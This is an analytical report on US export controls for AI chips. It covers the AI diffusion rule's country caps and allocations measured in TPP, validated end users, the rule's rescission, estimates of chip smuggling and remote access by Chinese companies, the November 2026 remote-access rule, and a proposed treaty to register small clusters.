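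Regulators could also **count accelerator memory**, the fast memory attached to AI chips. During training, this memory has to hold the model's weights and several other numbers for each weight, so it affects how large a model a cluster can train. Peak speed does not capture this. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A cluster of 101,000 H100s has about 8 million gigabytes, as does one of 57,000 H200s. A rule covering any cluster that passed either 10^20 operations a second or 8 million gigabytes would therefore apply to H200 clusters with little more than half as many chips as H100 clusters.

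A memory threshold needs the same boundary as a speed threshold, because someone still has to decide which chips' memory to add together. It would also become outdated as manufacturers put more memory on each chip. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from modelling that rules based on cluster size alone would leave a gap for anyone who deliberately splits a cluster, and recommends adding memory thresholds and chip tracking.

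## How did the AI diffusion rule cap each country's computing power?

A cap on a whole country avoids the question of where one cluster ends, because every shipment has a declared destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used country caps in the AI diffusion rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later as 90 FR 4544. It was an interim final rule, which becomes law before the agency has dealt with public comments. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May.

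The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required exporters to have a licence to send a top-class chip anywhere in the world. The rule exempted, capped or refused buyers based on where they were and where their parent company had its headquarters.

### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Treatment of top-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence and no cap for companies with headquarters in the group |
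| Middle group | Everyone else, about 150 countries | BIS would normally approve licences up to the country's allocation, then refuse them |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | BIS would normally refuse, whatever the quantity |

Commentators usually call these groups tiers 1, 2 and 3, as the law firm Perkins Coie does in its summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The figure of 150 comes from a critical Brookings commentary, *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025).

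Harithas (2025) pointed out in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the middle group included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland as well as Yemen. It also included Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, although all are NATO members. Harithas inferred that being an ally was not enough, and that the US government also wanted partners whose export controls worked like its own.

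A company's headquarters mattered as much as the location of its data centre. BIS would normally refuse chips for a Chinese company's data centre in France. An Indian company building in Germany had to apply for a licence that a German company did not need, though BIS would normally grant it.

Sales to the 18 allies carried light restrictions, although the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the sales as free of restrictions. A buyer in these countries had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the largest models, without permission from BIS. Once a buyer's purchases reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, about 16,000 H100s, the exporter also had to send the certificate to BIS.

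### From 790 million TPP to a number of chips

Each country in the middle group had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, so India and Iceland got the same amount. This was a single total for 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it all in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more, unless BIS changed the figure. BIS could raise the allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, for a country whose government gave the United States certain assurances. The White House described these as agreements to align the two countries' policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

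The number of chips an allocation covers is the allocation divided by the TPP of one chip. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so an allocation of 790 million TPP covers about 50,000 H100s. For a newer chip with a TPP of 36,000, the same allocation covers only about 22,000. The table uses the H100's unrounded TPP of 15,832.

| Chip | TPP | Chips in 790 million TPP | Chips in 1.58 billion TPP | Share of 790 million used by 20,000 chips |
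|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 99,800 | 40% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 43,900 | 91% |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 19,750 | 39,500 | 101% |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 26,300 | 152% |

If a company in a middle-group country got a licence for 20,000 H100s, the order would use 317 million TPP, or 40% of the country's allocation. That would leave 473 million TPP for everyone else in the country until the end of 2027, enough for another 29,900 H100s or 13,100 B200s. If the company ordered 20,000 GB300s instead, BIS could approve only about two-thirds of them.

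Harithas arrived at nearly the same counts and argued that a cap that seemed generous would become restrictive as chips improved. A capped country can buy fewer of the newer chips but does not lose computing power, because 22,000 B200s have the same peak performance as 50,000 H100s. It does fall behind countries without a cap, where buyers can spend as much as they like on the newer chips. Harithas put the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, which is small for a national limit when one company can spend more than that on a single site.

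An allocation of 790 million TPP equals 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits, about half the capacity at which the 2023 executive order required owners to report a cluster. Even the doubled allocation falls just short of that threshold. Harithas described the aim as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which he said the rule defined as 10^26 operations of training. The allocation could not have done this alone, because a country that put all its chips into one cluster and ran them at 40% of peak would complete 10^26 operations in 59 days.

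The allocations also did little to limit the total that American companies could sell abroad. Across 150 countries, they add up to about 7.5 million H100s, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock in December 2025. Most of those countries would never have come near their allocation. The cap mattered to the few where companies were planning very large sites. Harithas named Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose plans depended on buying more chips.

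BIS planned to add up the TPP of the top-class chips it licensed for each country from 1 January 2025 and to publish the running totals online. Chips that had arrived earlier did not count, although the regulation called the allocation a "permitted cumulative installed base". Exporters had to submit a purchase order with each application, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. These licences would usually last one year instead of the normal four. Both rules made it harder for a buyer to reserve part of a country's allocation for chips it might want later.

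### Chips that did not count

BIS counted only licensed chips of the top class against a country's allocation, so weaker or exempt chips did not reduce it. NVIDIA's H20 did not count, and gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 could go to the middle group of countries under the exception for non-data-centre chips. Another exception covered chips that private companies were developing, manufacturing or storing on the way to a customer, so a factory that put chips into servers did not use up its host country's allocation.

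The exception for small orders mattered most to ordinary buyers. Its yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s, covered a recipient's total purchases from all sellers. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not raise its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. Recipients had to certify that they were under the limit and email BIS when they reached it. Exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

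The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall under this exception, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. The exception's limit applied to each recipient rather than to the whole country, so a country's total imports could still have been large. Thirty companies that each bought the maximum in 2025 would have imported 807 million TPP, more than their country's three-year allocation.

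### Separate ceilings for approved companies

A validated end user is a data-centre company that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. The diffusion rule offered two versions of this status. BIS told exporters in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips sent to an approved company no longer counted against the host country's allocation.

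A national validated end user could come from any country outside the arms-embargoed group. It needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate, and each approval had its own ceiling, which rose every quarter until 2027. These are the ceilings in AGORA's copy of the rule, with the equivalent in H100s:

| Quarter | Ceiling per company per country (million TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
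| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all four | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure is a running total of what the company could have installed by then. Chips that broke or that the company sold stopped counting, so it could replace them. From the second quarter of 2025, one national user could have had more computing power in a country than the default allocation gave to all the unapproved buyers there. By 2027 its ceiling was 6.4 times the allocation. In newer hardware, 5,064 million TPP is about 140,700 B200s or 84,400 GB300s.

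Universal validated end users had to have their headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies. One approval covered data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, and BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days where appropriate. Their limits were shares of the company's own computing power, measured in TPP:

- No more than 25% could be outside the United States and the 18 allies.
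- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States had to keep at least half of its total at home.

An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia and 250,000 in the middle group as a whole. If it had placed 7% of its computing power in each of three middle-group countries, the group's 25% limit would have left only 4% for a fourth. To place 50,000 H100s in a single middle-group country, a company would have needed about 714,000 in total, which only the very largest cloud companies and AI developers could hope to own. A company could raise its limits abroad by building more at home. According to Harithas, who relied on SemiAnalysis data, more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and over 75% was in the allied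 group including the United States. The limits mostly preserved the existing distribution of computing power across the industry, though an individual company could still have had to change its plans.

How many chips could legally reach a country depended on who was buying them. Suppose a middle-group country has ten small buyers that each take the maximum every year from 2025 to 2027. It also hosts one national user and one universal user, and the universal user owns the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s worldwide.

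| Route | Limit | H100s by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the country | 49,900 |
| Ten small buyers | 26.9 million TPP each per year | 51,000 |
| One universal user | 7% of its total | 105,000 |
| One national user | 5,064 million TPP | 319,900 |
| Total | | 525,800 |

The country allocation accounts for less than a tenth of the total. A second national user could have added another 320,000, and the regulation did not limit how many approved companies a country could host. Approved companies were constrained by limits on the company and its data centres, while the country allocation was for buyers without that status.

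The conditions for approval also covered companies and sites. An applicant had to show that it had no ties to the Chinese military and no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from arms-embargoed countries. Its server rooms could not have windows, and it needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It had to report to BIS twice a year on the chips at each facility. A universal user had to give BIS the address of a new data centre 180 days before the first chips went there. National users had to provide lists of their customers.

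Approved companies needed permission to train a model above the rule's control threshold outside the allied group. The threshold was initially 10^26 operations, and the rule exempted models no more capable than the best open-weight model. Companies could still run models above the threshold for users in the middle group, and could fine-tune them there if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations. The rule therefore did not rely on the hardware ceilings alone to prevent frontier training.

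BIS left some cases unclear. In one passage it says that it may seek assurances from a country's government before approving a national user, but in another it requires an agreement between the two governments. It is also unclear whether an American company without universal status could get chips for a country that had used up its allocation. BIS would normally approve applications from companies headquartered in the allied group under one paragraph, but would refuse every application above the allocation under another.

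### Why limit countries at all?

In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited intelligence and homeland-security assessments that advanced models could help people with little expertise build chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It said the rule was meant to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. On its page for exporters, BIS justified the three-year schedule by citing the risks of unchecked proliferation of the "largest clusters at any given time".

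A country cap indirectly limits the size of clusters, because no cluster inside a country can contain more chips than the country has. It has a practical advantage over a direct limit on clusters, which is that BIS could apply it at the point of export without defining a network speed or inspecting cables. But the cap also counts chips at scattered sites that could never train a large model together. The limit on cluster size also held only for buyers BIS had not vetted, since approved companies could build far beyond the allocation.

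Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave a second reason in BIS's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), saying the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries. A third reason was smuggling. Harithas read the caps as an admission that the government could not police every data centre, so it would reduce the number of spare chips abroad that might end up in China. Washington could also offer governments a doubled allocation in return for stricter controls of their own.

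The AI developer Anthropic made one of the most detailed defences of the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 2025) urged the new administration to keep the rule and strengthen it. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI systems as early as late 2026 or 2027, and argued that the country that built them first would gain a decisive advantage. It said China had engineers and money but lacked computing power. DeepSeek's founder had named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint, and had estimated that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power to match American results. Anthropic argued that the rule had to cover third countries too, because companies could otherwise buy the same chips through them and get around controls on direct sales to China.

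Anthropic also warned that, without strong controls, data centres could move abroad as solar panel and lithium-ion battery production had. American firms had developed both technologies, it said, but Chinese firms now controlled more than 90% of solar panel production and more than 80% of battery production. This argument fits the limits on universal users well, because those limits required large American companies to keep most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries.

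The evidence is stronger for restricting China than for capping 150 other countries. Anthropic cited Epoch AI's finding that the computing power behind Chinese models had grown threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold for American ones. But the first controls on AI chips came in October 2022, after the slower growth began, so they can't be its only cause. Anthropic's estimate that training could cost ten times as much by 2027 applied to countries limited to the older chips that export rules allowed. Buyers in the middle group could still get the newest chips, but fewer of them. The case for the caps therefore rests mainly on preventing smuggling and keeping large sites in friendly countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

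### Abandoned two days before it applied

A new administration took office a week after the rule took effect, and the delay before companies had to comply gave it time to reconsider. Companies could use some parts of the rule immediately, such as the new licence exceptions, but the caps had not yet come into force in practice. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, weighed the options for a replacement and recommended keeping a modified version of the country tiers.

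On 13 May BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, told BIS staff not to enforce it in the meantime. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS said it would formalize the rescission with a notice in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later.

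According to the summary of Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), Commerce had only "initiated" a rescission of the rule. The title implies that the rescission was complete, and many accounts also treat the announcement as the repeal itself.

BIS does not appear to have published the formal notice by July 2026. The Federal Register's online entry for BIS's (2025) rule links to an item titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" in the government's agenda of planned regulations, but lists no published rescission. The entry could be incomplete, but copies of the export regulations are also consistent with there having been no rescission. On 28 July 2025, ten weeks after the announcement, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) still listed the 18 allies and the United States. The space below the list, for countries that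 had earned a higher allocation, was empty. CustomsMobile's copy from February 2026 still included the supplement.

The caps therefore seem to have remained in the regulations for more than a year after BIS decided not to apply them. No exporter had to comply with them, because Kessler's instruction came before the deadline. Until BIS publishes a rescission, a later official could in principle withdraw that instruction without writing a new rule, though exporters who had relied on it would have good grounds to object.

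## Could country caps be counted and enforced, and what followed them?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never put its country caps into operation. Its new rule on renting chips abroad, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after BIS announced that it would do so. Any judgement of the caps therefore rests on how BIS planned to count chips and on where chips have gone without a cap.

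### Shipments and stock

BIS planned to add up the chips it licensed for each country from January 2025, which measures a flow, the amount approved over a period. Its stated concern was large clusters, which depend on the stock, meaning all the chips in a country at a given time. The allocation would have worked as a limit on the flow, because a country that used it up would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Under a limit on the stock, a country that scrapped 10,000 old chips could import replacements. Harithas nonetheless describes the allocation as an "installed base cap", which would make it a limit on the stock.

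Suppose a middle-group country already has 40,000 H100s when the count begins. Over three years, its companies get licences for 20,000 H100s, then 10,000 B200s, then 1,800 GB300s, and all the chips are delivered. Several smaller buyers together buy another 100 million TPP a year under the exception for small orders. In 2026 one company buys 8,000 Ascend 910Cs from Huawei, and another sells 5,000 H100s to a buyer abroad. In 2027 a third company scraps 12,000 H100s. The table shows the country's account in millions of TPP.

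| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 633 | 1,050 | 1,531 |
| Licensed chips | +317 | +360 | +108 |
| Small orders | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Huawei chips | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Sold abroad | 0 | −79 | 0 |
| Scrapped | 0 | 0 | −190 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 1,050 | 1,531 | 1,549 |
| BIS's running total | 317 | 677 | 785 |

At the end of 2027, BIS's total is just below the allocation of 790 million, but the country has almost twice that much computing power. In the final year, BIS's total rises by 108 million, while the country's stock of computing power rises by only 18 million.

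The chips from before 2025 cause the largest error, but a single census could have corrected it. BIS could also have estimated most of the small orders, because exporters had to notify it before any shipment of more than about 200 H100s. Huawei chips are harder to count because no American exporter is involved. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips "risks violating" its regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning may deter some buyers, but BIS still would not know how many chips the others have.

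Licences can also overstate shipments. If a buyer cancelled half of an approved order, the total would be too high until BIS corrected it.

For validated end users, the diffusion rule did limit the stock of chips, and their twice-yearly reports would have let BIS subtract the chips that broke. Extending this to a whole country would require reports from every owner, and the country's own government is better placed than BIS to demand them. Malaysia has moved in this direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

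### Chips that end up in China

Smuggling was one reason for capping countries that were not themselves a concern. It also makes the count less reliable, because a chip smuggled on to China is still counted under the country it passed through.

Estimates of chip smuggling into China have grown. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the number of smuggled chips at up to 12,500 a year, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power and 13 times one country's default allocation. Evidence from indictments and investigative reporting alone supports a figure of nearly 300,000, close to the low end of the range.

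Customs records give some idea of how many chips are smuggled along a single route. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. At the $25,000 per chip that Harithas's figures imply, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 128,000 H100s. The real number would be lower, since a server costs more than its chips. Two countries' records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently.

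A cap would have limited how much could leak through any one country on ordinary licences. If Malaysia could import only 50,000 H100s that way by 2027, no more than 50,000 of them could go missing. This is an advantage over licensing without a ceiling, but the caps would have done little to limit the total smuggled through all countries. Buyers could have spread their orders over several countries, and the allocations added up to about 7.5 million H100s, more than ten times the median estimate of everything smuggled by 2025.

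### Renting from another country

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a foreign data centre. A country cap counts these chips where they are installed, so if a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, they use up Malaysia's allocation and add nothing to the total for China.

BIS had long treated the rental of computing capacity as outside its authority. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised companies that the provider ships nothing to the user. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to be wary of data centres that train models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence, but it did not ban the practice.

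The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access provided 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22%. Both figures appear in *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The institute puts remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expects it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* from the Russian news site ServerNews. That would be a third of China's total, a share Singh also reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

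These estimates are uncertain. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the rented share at a fifth in November 2026. The April estimate, made with an earlier version of the model, was more than a third. Even at a fifth, renting is too large to ignore, since a million H100-equivalents is 20 default allocations.

Malaysia is the largest hub. Harithas expected ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity there by 2027. That could power at most 900,000 H100s, and fewer once cooling and other equipment are included. Malaysia's default allocation would have covered about 50,000, so the diffusion rule would have limited this leasing unless BIS had approved the data-centre companies.

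### A handful of officers

BIS relies on export-control officers at American embassies to check that chips are at the locations listed in their paperwork. According to Mint, BIS had only eight of these officers worldwide in 2025, including one in Singapore who covered all of South-East Asia. Congress has since provided more money, and the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026. The president has asked Congress for enough money to raise it to as many as 65 a year after that.

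The diffusion rule set caps for about 150 countries, which would have been about 19 countries per officer with eight officers, or two or three with 65.

Visits sometimes work. In December 2025 an officer went to a South-East Asian warehouse to verify one company's servers, and the visit helped prosecutors bring one of the largest smuggling cases so far. The case is ongoing, and the indictment alleges that the company paid at least $510 million for servers and then shipped them to China. The servers had already gone before the visit, so it helped establish what had happened but did not prevent it.

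An officer can check an order by visiting an address, but to check a country's total, officers would have to visit every large site there, and they would still miss chips outside those sites. BIS would have had to rely on its own licence records, with visits as a deterrent.

### Objections to the caps

Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the diffusion rule "unprecedented and misguided" when the government released it, and said it would do nothing for American security. The company argued that America wins by competing and sharing its technology. Nvidia stood to lose sales, and its security claim is hard to reconcile with the later evidence on smuggling and renting. A cap on chips in Malaysia would have limited both, whatever its other drawbacks.

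Harithas made a more careful criticism, accepting that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term and expecting countries to move away from the United States gradually. Governments that had tolerated American controls aimed at China might see themselves as the next target. A group of them might build their own, less advanced AI industry to avoid depending on Washington. They would also have a reason to favour open models, because the rule controlled the weights of advanced models trained on American hardware but exempted weights that the developer published. China publishes many of the best open models, so a rule meant to contain China could have increased its influence.

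Defenders of the caps replied that most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States and allied countries, so few others would notice a ceiling. Harithas thought they overlooked the resentment the caps would cause, since telling a country that it is unlikely to lead in AI is very different from telling it not to try. According to Steptoe, Poland and Israel were among the allies that resented being in the middle group. But a few countries would have gained. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the exception for small orders would have let them buy modest quantities without one.

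The warning that capped countries would turn to China looks wrong in the short term. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chip output will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's shipments, according to ServerNews, and Huawei has to supply China first. The warning may still prove right over ten years, because a government that fears being cut off has good reason to support another supplier early.

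### 0.2 gigawatts against 68

Steptoe argued that the caps were tiny compared with the growth of the industry. It calculated that 320,000 H100s, the highest ceiling for a national validated end user (for 2027), would draw about 0.2 gigawatts. It cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI data centres would add 68 gigawatts to global power demand by 2027, 340 times as much.

The arithmetic is correct, since 320,000 chips at 700 watts each draw 0.22 gigawatts in total. But the comparison is wrong because the ceiling applied to one company in one country, while the forecast covers the whole world, including the United States and the 18 allies, where most companies faced no cap. If BIS had approved ten companies in each of ten countries, their ceilings would have totaled 22 gigawatts. The rule didn't limit the number of approvals, so it set no world total to compare with 68 gigawatts.

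Steptoe also counted only the power drawn by the chips themselves, though correcting for this changes the estimate much less than the first correction. An NVL72 rack of 72 GB200s draws 145 kilowatts, so a company that filled its 2027 ceiling with these racks would need about 0.25 gigawatts before cooling.

Malaysia is a fairer test. Harithas reports that the country had 0.1 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023 and that SemiAnalysis projected about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the newest Nvidia chips. That half is about 1.7 gigawatts. The default allocation, if used entirely for GB200s, would have taken up 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the suitable capacity. Seven national users at their 2027 ceilings would have needed roughly all of it.

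Steptoe's underlying complaint is therefore right for a country with plans like Malaysia's, which could not have gone ahead on ordinary licences. But the obstacle would have been BIS's willingness to approve individual companies, which a total in gigawatts does not measure.

### Agreements with the Gulf states

The Trump administration first replaced the caps with negotiations. In May 2025 it signed an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), under which the UAE would match its chip purchases with investments in American data centres, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Steptoe expected large deals that week for G42, an AI company in the UAE, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Either company could have applied under the diffusion rule to become a national validated end user, so Steptoe overstated the rule's effect when it wrote that the rule would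 have barred the deals.

The first large approvals still included a numerical limit. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That limit is 2.1 billion TPP per company, more than two and a half times the diffusion rule's default allotment for a whole country.

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favourable country group and published a list of recipients that need no licence for advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names them as UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a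 longer approval.

Other buyers in the UAE still need licences, which BIS will normally grant. A list of names is much easier to administer than a national total because an exporter only has to look up the customer. The list controls who receives chips but not how many, which depends on each company's budget. Selection also depends heavily on diplomacy. Poland could earn a higher allocation under the diffusion rule by meeting published conditions, whereas the UAE negotiated its status directly.

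### A share for China and an abandoned draft

Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, the total TPP of a chip model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China, provided BIS approved the licences. Those 300,000 chips would total 4.7 billion TPP, six times the default allocation for a middle-group country.

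This limit is meant to protect American buyers from shortages. It rises with American sales and does not count the computing power China already has, so it cannot hold China's total below any fixed level. It is easy to count, however, because the maker knows how much it sells to each country.

A draft rule reported in March 2026 came closer to replacing the caps, with tiers at about 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s. The higher tier applied to what a single company held in one country, so two companies with 150,000 chips each would have stayed below it even though the country had 300,000. In TPP, the tiers come to 60 million and 12 billion. The higher tier is 2.4 times the diffusion rule's highest ceiling for one national user and 15 times its default allocation for a country.

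The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March. Its thresholds never had legal force, and nobody should cite them as current limits.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The rule that finally replaced the diffusion rule sets no country totals. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, with comments open until 19 January 2027. It abolished the allocations, the exception for small orders and both kinds of validated end user, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says parts of the diffusion rule survive, including the exception for chips that companies are manufacturing or storing on the way to a customer.

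| Measure | What it counts | Number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule allocation | TPP licensed for one country | 790 million | Rescinded, never enforced |
| China volume limit | TPP of one chip model sent to China and Macau | Half of shipments to American customers | In force |
| March 2026 draft | One company's chips in one country (higher tier) | 200,000 GB300s | Withdrawn |
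| UAE list | Named recipients | No total | In force |
| Remote-access rule | Computing power rented to Chinese and other restricted companies | 12 million TPP | In force |

The new threshold concerns a data centre's customers. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into 758 H100s or five NVL72 racks. The threshold is less than half of what one buyer could import each year under the old exception for small orders. At 16 bits, it equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, about 1/130 of the capacity at which the 2023 executive order required a report.

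If a Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 700 of them to Chinese companies, the total is 11.1 million TPP and this control does not apply. If it rents them 800, the total is 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence. Two sites that rent out 400 each also reach 12.7 million if they are "linked data centers", meaning sites on a network that work as one pool of resources. BIS set no minimum speed for the network, so it is again unclear where a cluster ends.

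The new rule also covers some of the chips already in place, which the diffusion rule's country total did not. A data centre that starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if the chips arrived years ago, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

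BIS relies on sellers to find out who a data centre's customers are. Exporters must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a restricted use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Nvidia and server makers therefore take on some of the work that BIS's few officers could not do, though a seller has less reason than an inspector to check thoroughly.

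BIS also still sets rules by country. Exporters now need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers especially likely diversion routes. That brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Exports to US-headquartered buyers in these five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them monthly. BIS will therefore have records of most advanced chips that legally enter Malaysia. It could use them to calculate the running total that a country cap would need, although there is no cap.

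The rule still leaves some large gaps. Because it covers exports, a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show. Alibaba and ByteDance both run such systems and build advanced AI models, so officials will have to establish what each company uses each group of chips for.

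The legal basis is open to challenge. BIS claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence if Chinese companies used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, a site with 600 H100s all rented to one Chinese company needed a licence, even though it is below the new threshold. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

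The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year and has not said how it will decide them.

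Companies and governments have begun to react anyway. Singapore said it was studying the details (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Mint reports that the Malaysian arm of the data-centre operator Damac, which supplies Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. Some people in the industry expect smaller operators with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China instead. BIS, which can at least ask about rentals, may never record those smuggled chips.

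## What would it mean to regulate computing by facility?

The November 2026 rule affects foreign data centres only through the companies that sell them chips. A facility rule binds whoever builds or runs the site, for as long as the site operates. The diffusion rule would have put some such duties on validated end users, but only as a condition of getting chips. Most other AI proposals set their thresholds in chips or operations per second, and none is in force. Governments have been more willing to regulate data centres' electricity and water use or their resilience to attack, and those rules set thresholds in megawatts.

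### A register that starts at 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes by far the lowest threshold. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in facilities that governments have declared and opened to monitoring. This rule is meant to make the treaty's limits on training enforceable, which are a ban on runs above 10^24 operations and a requirement for approval above 10^22. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

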